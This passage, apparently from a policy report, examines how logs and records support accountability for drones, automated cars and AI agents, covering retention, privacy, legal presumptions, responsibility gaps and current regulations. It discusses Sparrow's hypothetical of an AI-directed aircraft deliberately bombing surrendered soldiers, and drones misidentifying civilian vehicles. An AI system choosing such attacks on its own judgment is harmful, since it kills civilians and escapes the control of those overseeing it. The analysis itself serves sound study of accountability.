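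*Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns* (Bultman, 2026) drew attention to the vague and missing entries in November, while the city was considering a more permissive drone policy. The police commission had passed the policy five to one in October, but the Board of Supervisors still had to approve it (Solinsky Duryea, 2026, *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest*).

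The San Francisco Police Department's February draft of *Department General Order 10.12* (2026) puts one manager in charge of drone operations, flight records, data access and ensuring that audits take place. An auditor who answers to that manager would have little independence. City departments may also withhold flight logs when publishing them would compromise security or safety, according to *SF drone surveillance* (2026), an advocacy article in SF Bay View.

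Incomplete logs can still be useful. LAist reports that a public portal showed more than 30 Los Angeles police flights during a protest on 31 January 2026. Nobody could have made a similar check in Philadelphia, because the police had not disclosed any flight paths by April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

A flight log may also lack the approvals needed for a complete audit trail. When Open Vallejo, a local newsroom in California, asked for the authorisation of each flight, the city produced only four emails in which a police captain appeared to approve all future flights.

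### How long records last

Retention periods vary from an hour to several years, and often nobody has chosen them with an investigation in mind.

| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Draft ethical black box with 1,800 records | 1 hour of operation |
| Airliner's cockpit voice recorder | 2 hours, or 25 on newer large aircraft |
| PX4 log on an 8 GB card | About 33 hours of flight |
| Prompts and answers sent through OpenAI's business interface (2025 terms) | Usually up to 30 days; not stored under a zero-retention agreement |
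| Police flights on some Motorola portals | 30 or 60 days on public view |
| Tesla's copy of the Key Largo snapshot | More than 5 years |

Injured people and their families can take much longer than 30 days to ask for records. Benavides' family sued three days before the second anniversary of the crash, and Angulo sued more than a year after that. The request for the data came four years after the crash. Unless someone had acted to save the others, Tesla's copy would have been the only record in the table sure to exist by then.

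OpenAI and Anthropic have offered approved business customers zero-retention agreements, under which they generally do not store prompts or answers once the model has replied. A hospital or bank has good reason to want this, because it prevents patients' or clients' details from being stored on another company's servers. But if the customer's software agent then makes a harmful payment, any copy the customer kept of what the model read is the only one. Ezell and colleagues recommend that both developers and the companies that deploy agents retain information for investigators, but under these agreements the developer cannot retain the agent's inputs and outputs.

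As a compromise, the AI company could keep only the time, the model version and a hash of each input and output. That would take around 100 bytes per request and contain no readable text. The customer would keep the full log, and an investigator could check it against the hashes.

A court can suspend ordinary deletion. In May 2025, in a copyright suit by *The New York Times* and others, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected that this harmed users' privacy. The order did not cover data under zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI did not store that data. The obligation ended that September.

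### Privacy, trade secrets and military secrecy

There are sometimes good reasons to keep a record closed. The garden drone's camera would also have filmed the neighbours. One entry in San Francisco's public log describes a domestic violence call and gives the date, nearest intersection and case number, which might be enough for an acquaintance to identify the household. The city's Public Defender and others opposed the new drone policy in *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (San Francisco Public Defender's Office, 2026), partly because they considered its limits on keeping and sharing data too weak. People who want better flight logs may also want the police to delete the video sooner.

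Every stored copy can leak. DroneXL (2026) reported that for about six months, anyone with the right web address could watch live video from five San Francisco police drones and read the names and email addresses of six pilots. Removing names protects people only partly, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that identify people in supposedly anonymous data.

Better security protects a car's recordings from thieves, but it can also shut out independent investigators. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened access to its crash data and that he could not recover the snapshot from a similar crash today. A family in a similar case may therefore have no way to check a company's claim that the data does not exist.

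Trade secrets are easier to accommodate. A manufacturer may not want competitors to see its detection thresholds, but it can show them to a judge and the other side's experts under a protective order, which limits who can read the record and what they may do with it. The judge in the Montana rail case issued such an order. Commercial secrecy is therefore rarely a good reason to withhold a log from everyone.

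Military secrecy is a harder problem, because a state may refuse to show the record even to its own judges. In 1948 a US Air Force B-29 crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued for the accident report. The Air Force refused to let the trial judge read it in private, so he treated negligence as established. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court reversed the decision and accepted the claim of secrecy without reading the report. The report became public decades later. It described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment on board, but courts declined to reopen the case.

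### Four ways to weaken the holder's control

Depositing a copy with a third party works best before anyone knows there will be a dispute. Over five years, the fleet of 100 delivery drones described earlier would produce about 18 GB of decision records, which would fit on a small memory card, and almost 1.4 million GB of video. The operator could therefore deposit the decision records every day and the video only after an incident. To protect privacy, it could encrypt the deposit and give the key to a separate organization.

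The depositary must also be independent. An insurer that would pay the claim is a poor choice, and so is a supplier that wants its contract renewed. In the Tesla case, the highway patrol became a depositary by accident. It could not read the computers but kept them for five years, and without them the plaintiffs would have had no case about the missing data.

Under a second arrangement, the holder keeps the record sealed until a court orders it opened. This suits trade secrets and private video, but it is slow and can fail if the court relies on the holder to search for the record. In Florida, a judge told Tesla to produce the reconstructed crash video if one existed, and Tesla replied that it had nothing more. An order that lets a neutral expert copy the storage would not depend on the company's search terms.

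Publishing redacted logs lets many more people examine them. Redacted logs are good for finding patterns, such as flights over protests, but a crash investigator usually needs the details that redaction removes. Because the publisher chooses what to remove, published logs should keep a row for every flight, mark what is missing and give the reason. AH Datalytics provides a partial check by storing the data it collects each month in a public repository. If San Francisco deleted a flight from its log, the flight would disappear from the current version of the site, but anyone could find it by comparing that version with an older one.

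The remaining remedy is a legal presumption that a missing log would have counted against the party that lost it. Suppose an injured person brings a $1 million claim against a drone's operator, with an 80% chance of winning if the drone's log is available and a 30% chance if it is not. Losing the log saves the operator an average of $500,000. If the only sanction is to pay $100,000 of the other side's costs, the operator is still $400,000 better off on average. A presumption that restored the 80% chance would remove that gain.

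US federal courts can apply such a presumption to lost electronic evidence only if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it. If the loss was careless but harmed the other side, the judge may order only what is needed to repair the harm, as Sidley's summary explains. Intent is hard to prove, particularly when the evidence of it is in the files of the company that lost the record.

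The European Union's new product liability directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce. The presumption does not require proof of intent, and the maker can try to rebut it. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the maker's disposal, so a company that deletes its logs after 30 days may have nothing to disclose and might escape the presumption.

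A stricter rule could also cover logs that a company had a duty to keep. It would have to allow for losses that are no one's fault, such as a memory card destroyed by a battery fire. A fair version would distinguish data destroyed in the crash from data lost after it reached the company. The company would have to explain the second kind of loss, since only it controlled the servers.

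## From a record to a responsible person

A complete and authentic log from a drone that had killed civilians would show a court what the cameras captured, how the software classified it and who launched the drone. The court would still have to decide whether anyone deserved blame, and some philosophers argue that nobody deserves blame for deaths caused by certain machines.

### The responsibility gap

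Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) defines such a gap as a case where the leading theories of moral responsibility assign less responsibility for an outcome than people strongly feel somebody should bear.

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual passes control from the maker to the user by describing how the machine will behave. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the candle's owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

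A machine that learns while it works upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. No user gave a wrong command, and the maker could not have predicted the delay because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Because it learns by trial and error, nobody can remove all its errors in advance. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to take responsibility for what it does. He does not expect society to give these machines up, and wants morality and law to deal with this gap in responsibility.

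Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects them all:

- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, they also cannot predict or control its choices, any more than parents control their grown-up children.
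- The commander accepted a risk, as an officer does who fires long-range artillery. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders do not determine what it does, and punishing the commander would be unfair.
- The aircraft cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but too young to bear responsibility. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

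A perfect log would not refute this argument, because in Sparrow's example it would prove that nobody ordered the bombing, as he claims. But the argument applies only to machines with a great deal of autonomy, and Sparrow accepts that the weapons of his time were still comparable to artillery. The Zaporizhzhia drones are too, if Ukrainian officials described them correctly, because people chose the petrol station and the kinds of object to attack. Matthias's clearest examples are machines that keep learning in use. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that some states have said they would never deploy weapons that do this. A drone with a fixed model can still surprise its makers, but they can test that exact model before anyone launches the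 drone.

### Responsibility for the launch

The most common reply is that people remain responsible for choosing to use the machine. A commander controls whether a drone takes off, where it searches and for how long, even if not which vehicle it attacks.

Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, that figure is no guarantee against a particular error, so it does not help to assign responsibility. This is the weakest step in his argument, because people often blame someone for taking a risk without knowing where the harm would fall. A driver who speeds past a school can be blamed without being able to predict which child will step into the road, and so can a commander who knows that one strike in ten hits a civilian vehicle but not which strike it will be.

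West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, calls the fear of an accountability gap overblown. She would ask three things about a commander:

1. Did the commander reasonably understand how the weapon works? Training records and the manual bear on this.
2. Did the commander authorise a use that was consistent with the weapon's purpose and with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict? The order and the mission file would show what the commander authorised.
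3. If the weapon behaved unpredictably or a subordinate misused it, did the commander meet the legal duties that followed? Investigators would need the reports and orders from after the attack.

West holds that if the answer to any of these is no and a war crime follows, the commander is liable. That is too simple, because a commander who misunderstood a weapon may only have been careless, which is usually not enough for a war crime. Her point that many civilian deaths in war involve no crime, whatever the weapon, is stronger. Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. Their disagreement therefore depends partly on how often investigations would find nobody to hold responsible, and there are too few documented cases to tell.

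Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, with what they call a "blank check". The record would be a signature dated before the weapon entered service. It would give the victims' families a named person who had to explain the deaths and might have to resign over them. It could not establish the intent that a criminal court looks for, because a person can accept responsibility for deaths they did not intend.

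Other philosophers reject the problem or doubt that it is new. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's case is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the dispute to older disagreements about responsibility, especially about how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. If they are right, better logs will not settle the dispute.

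### Two recorded misidentifications

A log can contribute much more to a legal case. In an invented example, a captain orders the launch of a one-way attack drone that searches for military trucks. The manual recommends a search area of no more than 2 square kilometres, but she sets it to 25. In the previous month, two reports described the same drone model mistaking civilian vehicles for military trucks, first a tractor and then an empty school bus. The drone hits a baker's van and kills two people.

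Good records could settle most of the facts. The mission file would show who set the search area and which software the drone carried. The unit's message system would show whether the captain opened the two reports, and her training file would show whether she had taken the course on the drone's limits. If the drone sent its decision records before impact, they might show that its software gave the van a score of 0.71 for being a military truck, above the 0.60 needed to attack.

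The records could help the court judge whether the risk was unreasonable, whether she accepted it and whether she should have foreseen the deaths, but they would not settle those questions. The court needs the total number of flights, because two misidentifications in four flights would be alarming, while two in 400 might not be.

It also needs an estimate of the traffic. Suppose the software flags 90% of the military trucks it sees and wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles. In a small area with five military trucks and five civilian vehicles, only about 1% of the vehicles it flagged would be civilian. In a wide area with the same five trucks and 500 civilian vehicles, it would flag an average of 4.5 trucks and five civilian vehicles, so more than half of its possible targets would be civilian. The captain could foresee this from the error rates and a rough count of vehicles, without understanding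 neural networks, and the audit trail should show whether she had that information.

The captain's state of mind matters because most serious crimes require a particular state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element. Bo and colleagues compare this requirement in two treaties. Additional Protocol I of 1977 covers attacks on civilians carried out "wilfully", while the Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court, covers those directed "intentionally". The table applies their comparison to five versions of the captain.

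| What the records show | State of mind | War crime under Protocol I? | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She told the crew she wanted to hit civilian vehicles | Direct intent | Yes | Yes |
| She knew the area held only civilian traffic and that the drone was practically certain to attack some of it | Indirect intent | Yes | Yes |
| She read both reports, wrote that another mistake was possible and launched anyway | Recklessness | Probably, though lawyers still debate it | Probably not, though lawyers still debate it |
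| She never opened the reports | Negligence | No | No |
| There were no earlier errors, and no reasonable test would have revealed the fault | No fault | No | No |

The third version is closest to the example. The Red Cross's commentary on Protocol I and several international judgments accept recklessness as sufficient for guilt, while many scholars think the Rome Statute excludes it. On the same log, the captain could therefore be guilty under Protocol I but not under the Rome Statute. More data would not resolve this, because the disagreement is about the law.

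The treaties also differ on whether the attack must harm anyone. Protocol I requires that the attack kill or injure civilians, so prosecutors would need evidence that this drone caused the deaths or injuries. Under the Rome Statute, directing an attack at civilians is a crime even if no one is hurt.

The fourth version creates a bad incentive, because a captain who suspects that the reports contain a warning is less likely to be held responsible if she leaves them unopened. The mission software could remove that incentive by requiring her to acknowledge all recent error reports before each launch. National law may also punish negligence, as a crime in some countries and as a disciplinary matter in others.

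The oversized search area could also count against her. Bo and colleagues note that using a weapon outside the conditions approved in its legal review can help prove intent or knowledge. Failing to take precautions, such as checking what is in the target area, breaks international humanitarian law but is not in itself a war crime. A court can still treat it as evidence of the commander's intent.

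### The people who wrote the reports

The case against the captain depends on two reports that somebody chose to write. If a court convicts her based on them, crews elsewhere may stop writing such reports. Other commanders would then know less about the drone's errors, and more people could die as a result.

Aviation separates safety inquiries from blame for this reason, and there is some evidence that people report more when they feel safe from punishment. After Denmark passed a law in 2001 protecting air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. An airline or an army can learn only from errors it hears about, though these figures don't show whether the extra reports prevented accidents.

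The Danish figures are less relevant to automatic logs because fear of prosecution doesn't affect software directly, though it may affect the people who design it. A maker's lawyer could advise engineers not to log rejected options, because an entry that showed a safer choice would help anyone who sued. Legislators can deal with this by requiring a basic automatic record, so that no maker gains by recording less.

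Reports that people write need a different rule. It could bar prosecutors from using a crew member's report of a mistake against that crew member, unless the harm was deliberate, but let them use it to prove that the commander had received a warning. Commanders might then discourage their crews from writing anything down, so crews would also need a way to report outside their unit.

Armed forces already run several kinds of inquiry. Bo and colleagues describe US safety investigations, which usually follow technical mishaps and can lead to a separate accident investigation with witness interviews and further tests. They also describe administrative investigations, which several countries use to establish facts and can uncover failings that are not crimes. Administrative investigations may suit autonomous weapons particularly well, because the harm may come from small failures by many people.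 But critics say military investigators too often dismiss civilian deaths as regrettable accidents, and this would be easier to do if the only inquiry were a blame-free one.

### The person nearest the machine

Suppose the captain gave the order but a corporal pressed the launch button. The log has the corporal's staff number beside the time of launch, so he is the easiest person to identify. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) warns that blame often stops with such a person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology.

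One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it held too much water. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so they had inferred it from another tank, which misled them by staying full. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Newspapers still blamed human error. A log of the operators' commands would have supported the headlines, because it would have recorded the pump shutdown but not the missing display.

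Elish relies on case studies and press coverage, which show that blame can fall on the operator but not how often it does. The Tempe crash partly fits her argument. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She was partly at fault because she had not been watching the road, but she was the only person prosecutors charged, although the NTSB had also faulted Uber.

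A good record can also clear operators, so recording less about them would not solve the problem. The corporal's defence would need to know what his screen displayed, whether anyone had told him about the two misidentifications, how long he had to decide and whether he could refuse. Lawyers disagree about whether failing to abort the attack could itself be a war crime if the drone had a radio link and he saw the van. They would at least need to know whether the abort command would have reached the drone in time.

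The most useful change is to record more about the people above the operator. The "authorising person" field in the decision record has room for one name, but in this case it should have at least three: who pressed the button, who set the search area and who approved this model for use near civilians.

### Four routes to responsibility in war

The deaths in the van could lead to four kinds of legal claim, which need different records.

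| Route | What the accuser has to prove | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| The individual's crime | A prohibited act and the required state of mind | Orders, mission file, warnings the person read, log of the attack |
| The commander's failure to prevent or punish | A subordinate's crime, control over that subordinate, knowledge or a reason to know, and a failure to act | Chain of command, reports received, steps taken before and after |
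| The state's responsibility | Conduct that belongs to the state and breaks one of its international obligations | Evidence of whose drone it was, legal review, test and training records |
| The maker's liability | For a crime, deliberate or knowing help. For damages, usually a defect or negligence that caused the harm | Design changes, test results, warnings to the buyer, software version |

Suppose the captain's superior, a colonel, had also received both reports. Military commanders can be guilty under the Rome Statute if they should have known that their forces were about to commit a crime and did not take reasonable steps to stop it. Proving that a commander should have known is much easier than proving intent, so many lawyers see this rule as the answer to the responsibility gap. The two reports in the colonel's inbox might be enough to show that he should have known.

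However, the rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the captain was reckless and the court decides that recklessness is not enough, there was no crime for the colonel to prevent. Some scholars have compared a commander's relationship with a drone to the one with a human subordinate. Treating the drone as the subordinate would remove the need to show that the captain committed a crime, but a drone cannot form a criminal intent, and nobody can punish it. *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps* (2023) also examines whether a commander can effectively control a non-human subordinate.

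One proposed test of control is whether the commander can monitor the weapon in real time, change its instructions and abort its mission. A drone without a radio would fail this test after takeoff. An army should not be able to reduce its commanders' responsibility by removing the radio, so a court should also consider the control they had before launch.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because lawmakers designed it for human hierarchies, but then recommends the same doctrine for commanders who deploy weapons with foreseeable and serious defects. The recommendation makes sense only if deploying a defective weapon counts as the commander's own wrong, and in that case the prosecution still has to prove the commander's state of mind.

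The duty to punish is easier to apply. If the captain committed a crime and the colonel learned of it afterwards, he had to punish her or refer the case to the proper authorities. The relevant records date from after the attack, so the loss of the drone does not affect them.

Proving state responsibility requires the least information from the drone's log. West explains that whatever armed forces do in a conflict counts as the act of their state, even if they exceed their orders, so the accuser does not have to identify the captain. In a case like Zaporizhzhia, evidence that Russian forces launched the drone would be enough for this step. The Lieber Institute article questions whether an unpredictable machine's actions can always be attributed to the state. West answers that a state that uses a weapon based on probabilities accepts the risk of error. Her view seems stronger, because launching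 the drone was the state's act however the software behaved.

Showing that the state broke a rule is harder. Bo and colleagues say the law is unsettled on when an unintended strike on civilians is a breach rather than an accident. States also have duties before any attack, such as training their forces and, if they have joined Protocol I, reviewing whether new weapons are lawful. A state that skipped a required review would be in breach even if the drone never hit anyone. But other states rarely complain about such a failure by itself, and no state has to publish its reviews.

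A state found responsible must stop the violation and make full reparation, but the baker's family could not easily enforce this themselves. If they sued in a national court, the state might claim immunity or classify the evidence.

The maker's engineers would be difficult to convict. Their work may have ended years before the war began, and because many teams were involved, prosecutors might not be able to connect one person's decision to the attack. The Rome Statute also requires that someone who assists a crime do so for the purpose of facilitating it. An engineer who knew about both misidentifications but wanted the drone to hit only military trucks would probably not meet that requirement.

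A claim for damages does not require a criminal purpose, but military suppliers have defences that carmakers lack. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected contractors from some claims over the design of military equipment. The contractor must show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them, and that the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about but the government did not. The outcome could therefore depend on the contractor's record of its warnings. If the maker had told the army about the misidentifications, the warning would help protect the maker and strengthen the case against any officer who received it.

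### A complete file and a bad decision

An army could keep every record in the table and still launch attacks that it should not. Officers may come to treat a complete file as proof that an attack was lawful, and governments may cite good records as a reason to buy more autonomous weapons. Some already make a version of this argument. According to Bo and colleagues, the United States has said that such weapons could make violations easier to investigate, and the United Kingdom has said that accountability "might even be improved" by their automatic records.

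The best evidence for this worry comes from Gaza. The Lieber Institute article cites reports that Israeli personnel approved AI-proposed targets in an average of 20 seconds each, with an error rate of 10%. At that speed, one officer could approve 100 targets in 33 minutes, and a log would show a name and time for each. The reports suggest that people can formally approve targets with very little scrutiny. They do not show that keeping records made anyone less careful, which would require comparing these units with similar ones that kept no records.

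Recording how long each officer looked at a target and which images they opened would reveal hasty approvals, but only after the attack. To prevent an attack, the records have to trigger limits that the unit cannot waive. For example, an army could ground a drone model after its second misidentification until someone outside the unit had investigated, or its mission software could reject any search area larger than the manual allows. Either rule would have stopped the captain's launch.

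## What laws and standards require

No treaty requires an army to adopt limits like these, or to keep the log that would trigger them. Carmakers, airlines and some software companies are legally required to keep records. A law may require a machine to write a log, a company to keep it, or the company to report an accident to an authority, but few laws require all three. In the United States, for example, if a drone seriously injures someone, its operator must preserve any recordings, but usually no rule requires the drone to have a recorder.

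| Rule | Trigger | What someone must record or report | How long | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash recorder rule, light vehicles | Sudden speed change of 8 km/h, or an airbag firing | Speed, braking and other listed data | Locked if an airbag fired; otherwise a later crash may overwrite it | The owner; others with consent or a court order, and federal investigators |
| US crash reporting order, automated cars | Crash with the system in use during the previous 30 seconds | A written report | Due within 5 days for serious crashes | The road safety agency, which publishes a partly redacted version |
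| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | System switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, makes an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision | Event, reason, date, time and software version | At least 2,500 entries, meant to cover six months | National law decides |
| EU lightweight recorder rule, newer commercial turbine aeroplanes from 2,250 kg | Every flight | Enough data or images to show path and speed | Last 5 hours; 60 days after an accident | Mainly safety investigators |
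| US accident rule, drones | Death, serious injury, or substantial damage to a drone with airworthiness approval | Notice of the accident, plus any recordings that exist | Until the safety board releases them | The safety board |
| EU rule, drones flown beyond sight | Every operation | Information on operations and unusual occurrences | 3 years | The national aviation authority |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Use of the system | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | At least 6 months | Authorities, on a reasoned request |
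| US Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons | Development and fielding | Reviews and tests | No set period | Military reviewers |

### Cars

US law sets standards for crash recorders in cars but does not require manufacturers to fit them, though nearly all do. The standards cover vehicles with a gross weight of up to 3,855 kg, except motorcycles. The new 20-second recording window becomes compulsory in stages from September 2028.

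Manufacturers must also make a tool available for reading the data, so an injured person's lawyer doesn't have to rely on the carmaker to provide it. But this duty covers only the listed items, such as speed, braking and seat belt use, and not the video and Autopilot data that the plaintiffs in the Florida case wanted from Tesla.

Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, crash recorder data belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Other people need consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and research that doesn't identify the owner.

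In the European Union, by contrast, every new car registered since July 2024 must have a recorder, but the recorder may not store anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner. Authorities may use the data for accident research and analysis. The European data is therefore mainly useful for making future cars safer, whereas courts can use the data recorded under the American rule to decide who was at fault.

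Crash recorders do not notify anyone of a crash, so since 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has ordered manufacturers and operators of automated cars to report crashes. Under the version of the order that took effect in June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The order applies if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company must still report if the software handed over control at the last moment. But companies write their own reports, and Cruise's left out the dragging of the pedestrian. NHTSA could penalise the company only after learning the facts some other way.

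UN Regulation 157 comes closest to requiring a log of who was in control. It has been in force since January 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver steering. The car has to record each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or suffers a serious fault. The log must have room for 2,500 entries, or about 14 a day for six months. At an assumed 50 bytes each, these would take up 125 kB, so storage cost can't be the reason the regulation requires so little data.

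The timestamps only have to be accurate to within one second, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres. Entries that share a timestamp must indicate their order, so the log would show that a driver grabbed the wheel just before a collision, but perhaps not how long before. The log also does not have to record which objects the car detected. Had the Uber car in Tempe carried such a log, investigators would have learned from it that the software was driving and that the car made no emergency manoeuvre before the last moment, but not that the software kept reclassifying the woman.

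The rules on fully automated driving that the UN forum approved in June 2026 also cover data on the vehicle's movement and sensors around a collision. They probably do not bind anyone yet, because a UN vehicle regulation normally takes about six months to enter into force. They will not apply automatically in the United States, which lets manufacturers certify their own cars. A country that votes for a global technical regulation must start its own process for adopting it, but can still decide not to adopt it.

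### Aircraft and drones

Under aviation law, whether an aircraft needs a recorder depends on its weight, engine type and number of seats. The international standards' requirement for a full flight data recorder applies to aeroplanes above 5,700 kg. For aeroplanes that received their first airworthiness certificate after early September 2022, the EU has extended a simpler recording requirement to commercial turbine aeroplanes from 2,250 kg and to lighter ones with more than nine passenger seats. US rules for smaller operators mostly begin at ten passenger seats and cover aircraft with more than one turbine engine.

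These thresholds made sense when the people at risk were mostly on board. A delivery drone endangers people on the ground, but it falls outside the EU and US rules at any weight because it has electric motors and no seats. The garden drone weighs only a few kilograms, so it would also be hundreds of times too light to meet the European weight threshold.

American drone law relies on accident reports. Under Part 107, the ordinary rules for commercial drones under 25 kg, the pilot must report a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to other people's property within ten days, but does not have to keep a flight log. Part 107 does not allow paid parcel delivery beyond the pilot's sight, so companies that do this need a separate air carrier certificate. However, the air carrier rules base their flight recorder thresholds on seats and turbines.

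If the garden drone had broken the person's leg, its operator would have had to notify the NTSB immediately and preserve every recording until the board took custody of it. The duty to preserve recordings forbids the operator from wiping the memory card after a crash. It does not help if the drone never recorded what its camera detected, and an operator that logs less has less to hand over. The operator has neither duty after a near miss.

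Most US drones above 250 grams must also broadcast their identity, position and speed about once a second, a requirement called remote identification. A resident with a suitable phone app could use the signal to tell which company's drone was overhead. But no one has to store the broadcast, on the drone or elsewhere, so it can serve as evidence only if someone happened to record it.

In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed Part 108, a general rule for flying drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) beyond the pilot's sight. The rule is meant to replace individual permissions, which police departments were still using in February 2026. Those permissions can include record-keeping conditions, which bind only the operator that received the permission.

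In the EU, an operator that wants to fly a drone beyond visual line of sight usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment, or must declare that it will follow a standard scenario. It must then keep records of its operations, including any unusual technical or operational occurrences, for three years. That is long enough for many lawsuits, but the operator can meet the requirement with a logbook that a person fills in after each flight. An entry could record only that the drone delivered a parcel and struck someone. An authority can demand more in the authorisation, and it should for autonomous drones, since no pilot saw what happened.

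### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the only broad legal duty to log that depends on what software does rather than the kind of vehicle that carries it. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The high-risk list includes systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. The duty would normally cover an agent that rejects loan applications but not one that buys groceries.

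Article 12 describes the purpose of the log more than its contents. The log has to help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works in use. Only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, does the article list specific entries:

- the start and end time of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
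- the people who verified the result

Unlike flight logs and the UN's driving log, the last entry identifies a person responsible for each use. A provider of any other high-risk system could comply with a log that omits the options the software rejected and the instructions it had read.

Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider that built the system and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is much longer than AI companies commonly store prompts, but it would have been far too short for the plaintiffs in the Florida case. Neither the provider nor the deployer has to collect logs that only the other controls. If an agent's model runs on the provider's servers and its tools run on the deployer's, an investigator may need both sets of logs and a way to match them.

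Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if somebody died. The limit is two days for widespread violations and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This last rule addresses the risk that a company will update a model before the regulator can test it.

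These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Parliament and the member states then agreed to start them on 2 December 2027 for most systems on the high-risk list and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company that keeps no logs from its hiring software in December 2026 is not yet breaking Article 12.

Even after those dates, the logging duty largely doesn't apply to cars or to drones with airworthiness certificates. The Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle and aviation laws, and requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A drone maker that sold the same recognition software to a border agency and an army could have to log only the border agency's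 use.

Engineers will need a technical standard to know what counts as an adequate log. ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, have been working on one, ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, which had reached formal draft by late 2025. Following a standard is voluntary, but under the AI Act, a provider that follows a European standard formally recognised by the Commission is presumed to comply. The log fields the drafters choose may therefore matter more in practice than the wording of Article 12.

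### US rules on autonomous weapons

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test them under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most of them before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

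The directive has no minimum price or weight, so a $500 drone that selects its own targets can need the same review as a large aircraft. The reviews create part of an audit trail because they should show the test results and who approved the model. In the example of the baker's van, a court would want those records. But the directive does not specify what data the drone must record during an attack or how long anyone must keep it. It requires technology that relevant personnel can audit, and a designer might meet that requirement with good documentation and no flight log.

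The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, including one called "traceable". Under this principle, relevant personnel should understand the technology, and methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be open to audit. This deals mainly with how engineers built the system rather than with tracing an attack to its causes, so an army could satisfy the principle and still be unable to tell whether a particular drone mistook a van for a truck.

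Another Pentagon policy, on the law of war, requires personnel to report credible information about possible violations. This only works if someone has that information. If a one-way drone without a radio hits the wrong vehicle, the side that launched it may never find out.

### The UN talks and the word "traceable"

Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts tried to settle what an eventual agreement might contain.

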